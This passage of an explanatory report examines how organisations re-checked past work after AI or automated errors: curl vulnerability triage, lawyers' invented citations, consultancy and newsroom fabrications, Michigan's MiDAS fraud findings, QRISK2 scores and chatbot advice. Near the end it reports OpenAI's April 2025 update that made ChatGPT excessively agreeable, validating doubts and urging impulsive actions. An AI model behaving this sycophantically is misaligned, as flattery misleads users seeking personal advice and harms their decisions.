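unseen issues, for a total of about 290. False alarms among the 100 would inflate this figure, since two models seldom make the same one.

Audits of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, support the same conclusion. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code by one of Anthropic's models in May. On one day in October, the project disclosed 18 vulnerabilities from an audit by another company, Aisle. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes that Aisle's engineers and their AI tools found 35 vulnerabilities over about a year, more than anyone else ever had.

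### The work left for maintainers

Anthropic scans open-source projects free of charge. Most of the work is human reading, as it was for invented references. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. At half a day each, the 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take one person about 70 years.

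Anthropic responded with a service that sends findings, without human review, to projects that ask for them. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports. curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

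VulnCheck looked at the 34 reports that were public by 9 November. The curl maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six and left nine undecided. Even if they accept all nine, precision will be 44%, far below the security firms' 94.2%. Nobody had filtered these reports, and most were minor. The firms also ask whether a bug is real, while the maintainers ask whether it endangers users, so some of the 19 may still be worth fixing.

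Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that the reports are now typically accurate, if wordy, and that ignoring them would make users less safe. But he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten new ones were arriving each day in October. At half a day each, that is full-time work for five people.

Someone can filter the findings before the maintainers see them. GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Large companies can also assign paid staff to the problem. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

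### Sorting systems by consequence

curl's answer was to sort by severity. From 26 October 2026 it has handled low and medium reports in public, where anyone can help, and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of past submissions fell below the line. The project had to judge each report to sort it, but the private queue became much shorter.

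Amazon instead prioritized whole systems by how serious their failure would be, the same rule as reading the high-stakes letters first. In March 2026, after a series of outages, it began a 90-day reset of about 335 of its most critical systems. Sorting this way doesn't require knowing which lines AI wrote.

The reset included some review of existing code, but it mainly tightened the rules for new changes. Tighter rules make future faults less likely but do little about existing ones. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the outages, so the reset isn't evidence that such code is dangerous. It is a good example of how to choose a short list of systems to check when a company has far more than it can examine at once.

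### Why code can be easier to repair, and why it can be harder

Programmers can write *tests*, small programs that check whether code gives the right result, and run them again after every repair. Letters can't be checked this way. Also, when a company corrects the central copy of a program on its own servers, every user gets the correction at once, whereas the auditor with 6,000 faulty letters has to reach 6,000 people.

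This advantage shrinks when other people run the code themselves. They have to install the update, and Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have done so. A project may also support several released versions, each needing its own repair. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that programmers made in a project's main version but never carried over to a version people had installed. An auditor who looked only at the main version would wrongly conclude the problem was solved.

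Most programs also depend on components from other projects, so a repair may have to pass through several sets of maintainers before it reaches a user. Copied code is even harder to repair, because no update reaches it. Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure fragments in unrelated projects, which they attribute to programmers using the same models. The auditor can at least search for the repeated text, as she can with a false sentence in the letters.

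Repairs can fail or cause new damage. Keith Hoodlet co-authored a study of AI-generated patches for security flaws, which found that half of them don't work (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) checked 675 security-related changes that AI tools had proposed. An analyser found at least one new issue in 104 of them (15.4%), and 109 issues in the worst. Some of these will be false alarms, but a project that lets AI repair its backlog unsupervised could end up with a new backlog of issues caused by the repairs.

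Removing code is sometimes safer than repairing it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) covers an Anthropic project on 25 open-source programs. Reducing the *attack surface* means leaving less code within an outsider's reach. This resembles a blanket remedy, because a team can close off a little-used feature without first finding every fault in it.

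### Tracking how long defects stay hidden

All of these audits began after the code was in use, and most had to reconstruct its history. Chan and colleagues propose routine sampling of AI-made research code, which would record the history from the start, including when someone discovered each defect. The time between the change that introduced a defect and its discovery shows how long people relied on faulty work.

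Suppose a company accepts 1,000 AI-written changes in January and another 1,000 in July. By the end of December it has found 40 defects in the January group and 25 in the July group. The July count may be lower only because people had twice as long to find defects in the January changes. If they found only 20 of the 40 January defects within the first six months, the July code is doing worse at the same age.

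A longer average delay is harder to interpret. Reviewers may be falling behind, or they may be catching the obvious defects before release, leaving only subtle ones. A scan with a better model would also uncover many old defects at once and raise the average sharply, so the log should record what found each defect and when. The average also leaves out defects that nobody has found, so the company still needs to re-check a random sample of changes.

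Chan and colleagues expect automation to both help and hinder the search for errors. AI systems leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But researchers who no longer write the code may lose the close knowledge of it that they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the defect record together with a measure of how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and say that a rise in both at once could be a serious concern.

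## Law firms, consultancies and newsrooms that re-checked their own work

Outsiders could audit scientific papers and open-source code because both are public. Most of what companies write with AI is private, so usually the company has to do the re-check, and few companies seem to publish one. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,600 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. Published re-checks of other filings by the lawyers in those cases are hard to find.

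### Butler Snow

In May 2025 the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. The prisoner's lawyers noticed that five citations in two of the firm's motions were false. Some of the cases didn't exist, and others shared a name with a real case about something else. A partner had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. The colleague who filed the motions had checked the additions only for grammar and typing errors.

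For the first re-check, before a hearing on 21 May, the head of the practice group spent about four hours going through emails and drafts. The firm also checked its other filings in the case and nine filings from three other cases, and found nothing similar.

After the hearing, the firm checked much more of its work. Butler Snow (2025) told the court on 2 June that it had pulled every docket in Alabama's federal courts, and in the appeals court above them, on which any of five lawyers had appeared since April 2023. Of the 52 dockets, 40 contained citations, and the firm's own lawyers checked every one. It then hired another law firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the same 40 dockets using its own methods. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither team found another invented citation.

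Butler Snow paid for all this and did not say how much. If Morgan Lewis spent 15 minutes on each citation, the work took 600 hours. At $500 an hour, that would be $300,000, or $125 per citation, compared with the $20 the auditor pays to have one letter reviewed.

### What the clean result leaves open

Morgan Lewis checked every citation in the frame, so there is no sampling error and the rule of three doesn't apply. The check could still have missed errors, either because the frame left them out or because the checkers overlooked them.

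The frame covered only five lawyers at a firm of more than 350, and it left out state courts and federal trial courts in other states. It therefore excluded anything the head of the practice group had filed in a federal court in Georgia, where he was due at a hearing the day after the Alabama one. Documents that lawyers don't normally file in court, such as the three mediation statements he had looked at in his own quick search, were outside it too. The partner also said he had used ChatGPT for background on a witness and for a survey of prison policies, and a check of legal citations would not catch mistakes from those uses.

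Starting with these five lawyers was still sensible, because they had a known problem or were close to it. But a clean result for them is weak evidence about the other 350, any of whom could have ignored the firm's AI policy as the partner did.

The checkers probably missed few invented cases, if any, because they only had to look each one up. If each team had an 80% chance of spotting a given fake and the teams' mistakes were independent, a single fake would get past both 4% of the time, and five fakes would almost never all get through.

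Real cases cited for the wrong point are harder to spot than invented cases, as they are in scientific papers. Butler Snow counted them only if the legal point seemed "invented by artificial intelligence (as distinguished from likely human error)", so its lawyers had to guess the cause of each mistake. Morgan Lewis looked for real sources that did not support the point, whatever the cause, and reported none in 2,400. That is surprising, because people misread cases too. Either these five lawyers cite very carefully or the reviewers accepted doubtful citations.

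Butler Snow could have tested the re-check by hiding 30 false citations among the real ones and reporting how many Morgan Lewis caught. That would have added about 1% to the work.

### How the judge weighed it

In her *Sanctions Order* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not suspend them from practising in her district, because the two reviews reassured her that suspension was "not necessary to protect other courts or cases". She also released the firm without a penalty, citing its earlier warnings to staff and its response.

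The re-check's narrow scope matters less for the judge's decision than it would for most others. She was deciding whether the lawyers were a danger to the federal courts in her part of Alabama, and the re-check covered all their filings in those courts for the past two years. A client in Georgia, or one with a different Butler Snow lawyer, would learn much less from the same result.

Manasco gave little weight to assurances that were not backed by a search. The head of the practice group declared that he had known the partner to add a citation without verifying it only this once in over a decade. Manasco pointed out that he described no investigation that would have revealed other instances. The firm also argued that real cases supported the same legal points. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it, because a reduction would encourage lawyers who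 already feel sure of their conclusions to skip the checking.

Her order also extended the look-back at almost no cost. The three lawyers had ten days to send a copy to their clients, opponents and the judge in every pending case they had anywhere. Those people then had a reason to check the lawyers' filings, including the ones that Butler Snow and Morgan Lewis had not reviewed.

The firm had a strong incentive to report a clean result. According to the Alabama Reflector's *Montgomery, Alabama law firm says attorney's use of AI was 'isolated event'*, Manasco had agreed to let the firm finish its review before she decided on sanctions. But the firm also had good reason to be honest, because court filings are public and its opponents had just shown that they read them closely.

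### When the other side did the looking

The law firm Goldberg Segalla asked a judge to set aside a $24 million verdict against its client, the Chicago Housing Authority, over the lead-paint poisoning of two children. On 20 May 2025 the families' lawyers pointed out that one case cited in the motion, *Mack v. Anderson*, did not exist. Goldberg Segalla apologised and said that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the citation to one lawyer who had used AI. At a hearing on 17 July, its lead lawyer told the judge three times that the problem was limited to a single case.

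The families' lawyer then read more of the firm's filings. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. CHA* (2025) lists what he found:

| Filing | False or misused citations and quotations |
|---|---|
| Motion to set aside the verdict | 14 |
| Offer of proof, filed during the trial | 7 |
| Request for more time | at least 5, including a second invented case |

In one example, Goldberg Segalla said that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved the reduction of an excessive award, when the court had refused to reduce it. The housing authority later withdrew six of the 14 citations in the main motion.

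The search and the resulting motion for sanctions took 59.5 hours, a little over two hours per problem. Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews* (2025) adds that the families' side had only five days and looked at only part of the docket, so there may be more problems.

Goldberg Segalla could have found all of this first. Its lead lawyer said he could not be expected to check the 58 or so cases in the motion, but he had 58 days between the first complaint and the hearing. The firm could also have asked the lawyer who used ChatGPT what else she had drafted with it, and she had used it on all three filings. The day before the hearing, another judge had sanctioned her in a different lawsuit for about 12 invalid citations.

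The judge treated the failure to re-check as worse than the original mistake. He wrote that a lawyer who learns that some of her research is invalid must review the rest and disclose any other errors to the court. This is close to a legal duty to re-check past work. The Circuit Court of Cook County ordered the lead lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, and struck out two sections of the motion.

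The case also shows how much a re-check's findings depend on its review standard. Goldberg Segalla attributed only two of the errors to AI. If that is right, a re-check that counted only AI errors would have reported two problems when there were at least 26. A false citation written by a person would have harmed the families just as much.

In Nevada, lawyers failed to correct errors that their opponents had already found. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, was suing several brothels. A local lawyer on its team used AI on a motion, and one of the defendants listed the false citations in its response. The team's next brief also contained misquotations. The team filed corrected versions about a month after the defendant pointed out the misquotations.

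Masnick quotes the judge's ruling in a June 2026 article on the news site Techdirt. The corrected motion still cited one case that does not exist, and one real case for a point it does not address. It relied on both for its main argument. The judge seems to be describing errors the lawyers had left in, not new ones, although Techdirt's headline says the corrected motion had "more fake cases". NCOSE had six lawyers on the case, and one admitted at the hearing that they had not read the response that listed the errors. The judge ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

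A second reader with the defendant's list could probably have caught both errors in an afternoon. Unlike Butler Snow, these lawyers could not cite real cases that supported the same point. Their new local lawyer told the judge that he could find no Nevada law to support it.

### Deloitte and KPMG

Consultancies have published much less about their re-checks than Butler Snow did. Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about $290,000 for a 237-page review of a welfare compliance system. A welfare law expert noticed references to studies that don't exist and an invented quotation from a judge. Deloitte checked the report, confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and published a corrected version that disclosed its use of generative AI. It also agreed to a partial refund. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, the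 recommendations stayed the same.

About six weeks after news of the refund, a Canadian newspaper found similar errors in another Deloitte report, a 526-page health staffing plan that had cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, quotes Deloitte Canada as saying it had used AI for "a small number of research citations" and was correcting them. Nobody had announced a refund when Paoli's article appeared in late November 2025.

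Deloitte does not appear to have announced a re-check of its other reports after either case, though it may have carried one out privately. The Canadian report had been public since May, so a search of published Deloitte reports for invented references could have found the errors before the newspaper did. The lack of an announced re-check may be partly because the national firms in the Deloitte network are separate businesses. If each firm checks only its own work, a fault in a shared way of working can be found in one country without prompting a search in another.

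In both countries Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect its findings. That is possible, since consultants often add references to conclusions they reached in other ways. But the newspaper found that the Canadian report had relied on invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. If a conclusion rested on a paper that doesn't exist, someone has to show what else supports it, which replacing the footnote doesn't do.

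KPMG withdrew a whole report. It had published a study of how large organisations use AI agents, and several of them, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said that its claims about them were untrue, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The detection company GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, gives the results:

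| Citations in the KPMG report | Number |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a real source | 5 |
| Mixed real names with altered titles or invented details | 28 |
| Too vague to verify | 12 |

So 62% of the citations are bad, or 89% if the vague ones count. GPTZero sells software that finds such errors, so it benefits from a high number, but complaints from the organisations themselves make the overall finding hard to dispute.

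KPMG withdrew the whole report, which was reasonable given how few of its citations were sound. But the claims had already spread, and InternetUA reports that some had reached ChatGPT and Gemini. KPMG does not appear to have announced a re-check of its other publications. There was probably no client to refund, since the firm seems to have published the report on its own initiative.

Either firm could run a first search cheaply, because software can scan a document's references for a few cents. Listing the AI-assisted reports may be harder. Accounting Today cites a survey in which only 22% of respondents said that their organisation monitored its staff's use of AI. Without records of that use, a consultancy would have to choose which reports to check by their dates, as South Africa's Home Affairs department did.

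### Newsrooms

The technology site CNET had an unusually good list of AI-assisted work to re-check. From November 2022 it published 77 short finance articles that its editors had produced with an AI tool, and it labelled all of them. In January 2023 the news site Futurism pointed out mistakes in one about compound interest, including a claim that $10,000 saved at 3% would earn $10,300 in the first year. The correct figure is $300.

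CNET's editors audited all 77 articles written with AI and corrected 41 of them, or 53%, according to The Verge. Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief at the time, wrote that only a small number needed substantial correction. Others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names or vague wording, and a few contained phrases too close to someone else's. The 53% therefore includes articles with only minor faults, and without a similar audit of articles written by people, nobody can tell how much of it is due to AI. Human editors had worked on every article before publication, so the first round of editing had missed a great deal.

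The Cody Enterprise, a small newspaper in Wyoming, re-checked a new reporter's stories after a reporter at a nearby rival, the Powell Tribune, noticed odd quotations in them in August 2024. The Enterprise reporter had used AI and soon resigned. The Associated Press reported that the Enterprise's editor had found invented quotations in seven stories and still had more to check.

Some of the people he contacted told him that the quotations sounded like things they would say, but that they had never spoken to the reporter. An editor who judged only whether the quotations were plausible would have approved them. Checking a quotation properly means finding a recording or calling the person, which is slow but practical for one reporter's work over a few months.

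In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. Its editor-in-chief wrote that the staff had reviewed recent work, found no other problems, and believed the incident was isolated. He did not say how many articles they had reviewed, how far back they went, or whether they had contacted the people quoted. Butler Snow also called its case isolated, but it published enough detail for readers to judge that claim.

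### Who should do the checking

| Whose work | Who looked | Frame | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow | the firm and another it hired | 40 dockets | none |
| Goldberg Segalla | the firm | not stated | 1 citation |
| Goldberg Segalla | the opposing lawyer | 3 filings | at least 26 |
| KPMG | GPTZero | 45 citations | 28 altered, 12 unverifiable |
| CNET | its editors | 77 articles | 41 articles |
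| Cody Enterprise | its editor | one reporter's stories | 7 or more stories |
| Ars Technica | its editors | "recent work" | none |

These cases can't provide an error rate for AI-assisted work, because organisations have more reason to publish a re-check that found no further errors than one that did. Suppose 100 firms re-check their work, and 60 find no further errors while 40 find some. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second publish their results, there will be 30 reports of no further errors and four reports of more. A reader would conclude that 88% of firms had an isolated problem, when the true figure is 60%.

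The table is also biased in the other direction. Goldberg Segalla's errors are public because an opponent found them and took them to a judge. A firm that found three more bad citations and quietly fixed them would not appear in the table, and this may well be the most common outcome.

CNET's result suggests that an organisation can check its own work honestly. It helped that outsiders could read the same 77 articles and would have noticed if CNET had hidden errors. Most clients of a consultancy see only their own report, so they cannot check the firm's claims in the same way.

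Hiring an outside reviewer makes a re-check only partly independent if the firm still chooses what gets reviewed. Morgan Lewis chose its own methods, but Butler Snow chose the 40 dockets, so Morgan Lewis could not find errors in filings it was not given. The review would be more independent if the court or the client chose which dockets to cover and the reviewer reported to them directly.

A reviewer who wants to find errors will search harder, as the families' lawyer did in Chicago, but may also exaggerate. In the Chicago case, a judge read the evidence and decided which accusations were fair. The auditor with 200,000 letters has no natural opponent to search them, because each recipient sees only one letter. She could give a random batch, with personal details removed, to a charity that helps people challenge bad advice, and have someone neutral check what it finds.

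## Re-checking automated decisions and advice given to individuals

A person who gets a wrong decision from a government computer sees only her own letter, so she can't tell whether it is a single mistake or one of thousands. In Michigan, lawyers were among the first to notice a pattern, because confused people kept calling them about the same accusation.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. MiDAS followed fixed rules arranged in logic trees, as the appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw), and was not a language model. If a person didn't return a questionnaire, for example, the rules produced a finding of fraud.

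Another rule spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, lost his job at the start of February and claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he had no job. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* takes this example from a lawsuit and adds that when a worker and an employer disagreed, the system assumed the employer was right.

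Many people never had a real chance to answer. The questionnaire went to an online account that few of them checked once their benefits had stopped, and they had ten days to reply. The fraud notice then went by post, often to an old address, and became final after 30 days. The agency could demand the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

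The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. It re-checked a small number of old ones late that year, but the main review began only in 2016, after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for one. The state at first replied that its law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Levin said the US Department of Labor had told the state that this limit didn't apply where the agency had broken federal rules.

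The first review ended in November 2016. By then the agency had re-checked 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and reversed 20,965 (93%) of those, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In January 2017 the agency agreed to review the rest, and it finished that August.

| Fraud findings | Number | Reversed | Share reversed |
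|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer alone, the rest | 17,768 | about 13,100 | about 74% |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The agency did not publish the second row, but it can be calculated if the first batch was part of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone, which it almost certainly was. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the cases the agency reviewed in 2016 as "auto adjudicated by the computer", and the Associated Press (2017) also reported that the computer alone had decided them.

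State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. The agency reversed about 34,000 of the 40,195 findings, or 85%. Subtracting the first batch leaves roughly 13,100 reversals among 17,768 findings. A total of 43,928, reported by the Michigan small-business association SBAM, narrows the reversal rate for those findings to between 73% and 74%. The rate is still approximate because the agency's categories shifted. The agency put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 28,000 in May and 22,589 in August.

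### What the first batch could not show

Applying the first batch's rate to the other 40,357 findings would have predicted about 37,700 more reversals, but there were about 23,000. Even among findings the computer made alone, the prediction would have been about 3,500 too high.

Kohl makes this mistake in *Automated Stategraft*, writing that MiDAS issued over 60,000 fraud determinations with a 93% error rate. That would mean about 56,000 were false, but the agency reversed about 44,000. The lower figure is still a terrible record, and it is enough to make the case against the system.

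It isn't clear how the agency chose the first 22,427, or why their rate was so much higher than in the other computer-only cases. The agency may have started with the weakest cases or applied a different standard in 2017. A random sample would have avoided the problem. If the agency had drawn 1,000 findings at random from the whole set in August 2015 and reached the same verdicts, it would have learned within weeks that between 67% and 73% of the whole set were unsound.

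The set of findings to review also grew, from the 53,633 the agency counted in 2016 to the 62,784 it had reviewed by August 2017, which involved 49,910 people. The review excluded another 4,955 cases because they had already gone through an appeal, so people who had appealed and lost did not have their cases re-checked.

The 44% for cases that staff had also handled shows that a person's involvement is a poor reason for leaving a decision out of a look-back, which matters for AI systems whose operators promise human review. The figure doesn't measure how much the staff helped, since the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. If Canada's immigration department ever re-checks refusals like Kémy Adé's, it should include the ones that officers verified.

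Staff may have done badly partly because they used the same faulty rule. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings that staff had handled, and gave these reasons:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| Wages averaged over a quarter | 72% |
| New information from the claimant | 15% |
| Information that arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| No overpayment | 5% |
| Sent back by the appeals body | 0.5% |

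### What a reversal meant

According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The review standard was whether the evidence supported a finding of fraud. A re-check for overpayment alone would probably have found far fewer errors, although the agency did not publish that figure.

The standard also determined what happened when evidence was missing. The US Department of Labor had ruled out averaging wages over a quarter, so the agency reversed findings that relied on it unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often didn't. Claimants who didn't respond in the original process were found to have committed fraud, but in the review they were cleared if the employer didn't respond. The review's default was fairer because the state was making the accusation.

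One rule explained most of these reversals, so the agency could have cancelled every finding that rested on averaged wages and reopened only those for which it had better evidence. A language model's faults would probably be more varied, so cancelling the output of one rule would not be an option.

The agency could also have started with the people who had lost money, since it knew whose wages and tax refunds it was taking. The first batch led to refunds for 2,571 people, about one for every eight reversals, because in many cases the agency had not yet collected anything. The ordering rule puts the people who had lost money first because every month of delay adds to the harm.

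Michigan reviewed its own unemployment fraud findings. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that the US Department of Labor oversaw the review of the first batch. The state reversed most of the findings it reviewed, even though it had a financial reason to uphold them. Penalties and interest had helped increase one of its funds from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

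### Refunds and the harm they left

The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million. Separate compensation took much longer:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins making fraud findings |
| August 2015 | The agency stops the automatic findings |
| January 2017 | A court approves a halt to collection until staff have reviewed each finding |
| August 2017 | The agency completes the look-back |
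| October 2022 | The state agrees to a $20 million settlement |
| January 2024 | A court gives final approval, and payments can start |

For 17 months after the agency turned off the automatic findings, it could still collect debts based on them. An organisation can suspend the effects of decisions before it knows which ones are wrong, and doing so here would have prevented more harm than a faster review.

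Michigan Public (2023) puts the number of people the system wrongly accused at about 40,000, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves. A 2019 court decision had also reduced the number who were eligible (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 people shared the $20 million, an average of under $7,000 each (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Their lawyer said his team had worked for more than a year to make sure every claimant was heard (State of Michigan, 2024, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*).

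Repaying the money could not undo all the harm. Brian Russell, an electrician, first learned he was accused of fraud when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. When he finally reached the agency by phone, he found out he was too late to appeal. A judge later dismissed the charge and the agency returned most of the money, but by then he had declared bankruptcy, moved into a friend's basement and gone without some of his diabetes treatment. Undark reports that more than a thousand of the accused filed for bankruptcy. Carr adds that many people spent their refunds on legal fees from fighting the accusation.

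The state had also prosecuted some of them, and in July 2017 it dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*.

Carmelita Colvin's case suggests that the look-back missed errors too. Her employer reported that she had quit, but she believed she had been laid off, and the agency billed her for over $13,000. In 2017 a sheriff's office turned her down for a job because of the fraud charge and the debt. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, more than two years after the look-back ended, so the reviewers had either upheld the finding or never looked at it. At the hearing, the employer admitted that her account was second-hand, which a reviewer could have learned with a phone call but not from the file.

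In March 2020 the head of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that Michigan was still pursuing close to 20,000 people. The review had upheld about 18,900 findings, so these may largely be the same cases, and the disagreement may be about whether the reviewers were right. Nobody seems to have tested the reviewers' decisions by re-checking a random sample of the upheld findings.

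### A heart-risk calculator in British surgeries

British doctors re-checking patients' heart risk scores in 2016 had a better list to work from. The scores came from QRISK2, a formula that estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors use it when deciding whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, a records system in about 2,600 general practices. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) traces the errors to missing clinical codes and to mistakes in translating one coding scheme into another. The formula was sound, but it was applied to incomplete medical histories, in some cases as far back as 2009.

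The regulator, the MHRA (2016), described the risk to patients as low and told them to keep taking their medicines. It first referred to a "limited number of patients". TPP then put the number at 260,000 to 270,000, and Pulse, a magazine for doctors, later reported that it was closer to 300,000.

TPP could find these people because the scores and medical histories were still on file. It recalculated each patient's risk and gave every practice a list. A national health data body traced patients who had moved to practices with different software, and sent their old and new scores to those practices. In Michigan, by contrast, even the original accusations had often gone to the wrong address.

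As Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, doctors were to review four groups in this order:

| Order | Treatment | Old score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no statin | under 20% | 20% or more |
| 2 | no statin | under 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | on a statin | 10% or more | under 10% |
| 4 | high blood pressure, no drugs for it | under 20% | 20% or more |

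The first group also included patients who needed a statin because of another condition, whatever their score. The order closely follows expected harm. Correcting a score from 3% to 5% would not have changed anyone's treatment, so it could wait.

The recalculated scores were useful for deciding on treatment but a poor measure of the error rate, because TPP used patients' latest records and part of any increase might be due to their being five years older. For the third group, who were taking statins, the correct score could not be determined. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a patient who now scored 8% might have scored well above 10% without the drug. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this uncertainty to the patient, who could stay on the statin or try stopping it.

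Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half of practices had not opened their lists when NHS England checked that summer. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could later claim £6.50 for each patient they reviewed, at TPP's expense, which would come to £1.95 million for 300,000 patients. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to start any new treatment, about 16 months after TPP fixed the fault.

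By that date each practice also had to declare how many records it had reviewed and how many patients needed a consultation. The totals would have shown how much of the work was useful, but NHS England does not appear to have published them. It is therefore unclear how many patients started or stopped a drug, or whether anyone had a heart attack that a correct score might have helped to prevent.

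### Notices to users of AI advice

An AI company that withdraws a faulty model has some of the same information as TPP. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, to the point of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised new tests and clearer announcements of future updates, but did not mention contacting the people who had asked for advice while the faulty update was in use.

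A list of the affected accounts would have been easy to draw up, since OpenAI presumably knew which accounts had used the model on which dates. Finding the harmful answers would have been much harder, because there was no correct score to recalculate. Suppose a user wrote that she wanted to leave her job and the model called it a brave decision. That might have been good advice, but to judge it a reviewer would need to know about her savings, her employer and her other options, and the chat would contain only what she chose to mention.

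OpenAI could still have told those users in a short message that the model had been too agreeable between certain dates, and that they might want to reconsider any decision it had encouraged. This would have taken little effort, and nobody would have had to read any chats.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered one AI company, DoNotPay, to email its past customers. DoNotPay had sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which produced legal documents and advice. The FTC charged that the company had neither tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its accuracy. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and, within 180 days, to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 and whose address it had. The company also had to report after a year how many customers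 it had identified.

The notification was well organised, but the message was of little use to anyone with a faulty document. The FTC had described it as a warning about the limitations of the service's law-related features, but the required text is mostly about advertising. Its subject line refers to a false advertising settlement, and the body explains that the company can no longer claim without evidence that its service works like a real lawyer. It doesn't advise customers to have their old documents checked or mention that a deadline might be running. A customer who had sent a badly drafted demand letter in 2023 could read the whole email without realising that it concerned her.

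### Deleted chats and unknown reliance

To re-check a chatbot's past advice properly, a company would have to read old conversations, many of which may have been deleted. If it deletes chats after 30 days and discovers a fault 90 days after it began, it can't re-check the first 60 days of affected chats. It could keep all chats for years, but that would expose every user to the risk of a leak for the sake of a re-check that might never happen.

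The conversations are also unusually private. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey for Uswitch, a price-comparison service, in which 17% of British adults, and 35% of those under 35, said they had told an AI something they had never told another person. Some of these people would be more upset to learn that a reviewer had read their chat than to learn that one answer in it was wrong.

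A company could instead delete the text of each chat and keep only the account, the date and the model version. It could then send notices, but it could not tell which users needed one. Adding a topic label would narrow the list, though a label such as "bankruptcy" itself reveals a lot about the user. If the company kept the chats, a program could search them for a specific error, such as an out-of-date tax allowance, and post a correction in each affected chat without any employee reading it. The program could not reach people who had used the chatbot without an account.

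Even with the full text, the company would have to ask users whether they had relied on the answer, whereas Michigan knew whose wages it had taken. In the Uswitch survey, 18% of adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a commercial survey of what people remember doing, but it suggests that the company couldn't safely assume that nearly everyone or hardly anyone had relied on the answer.

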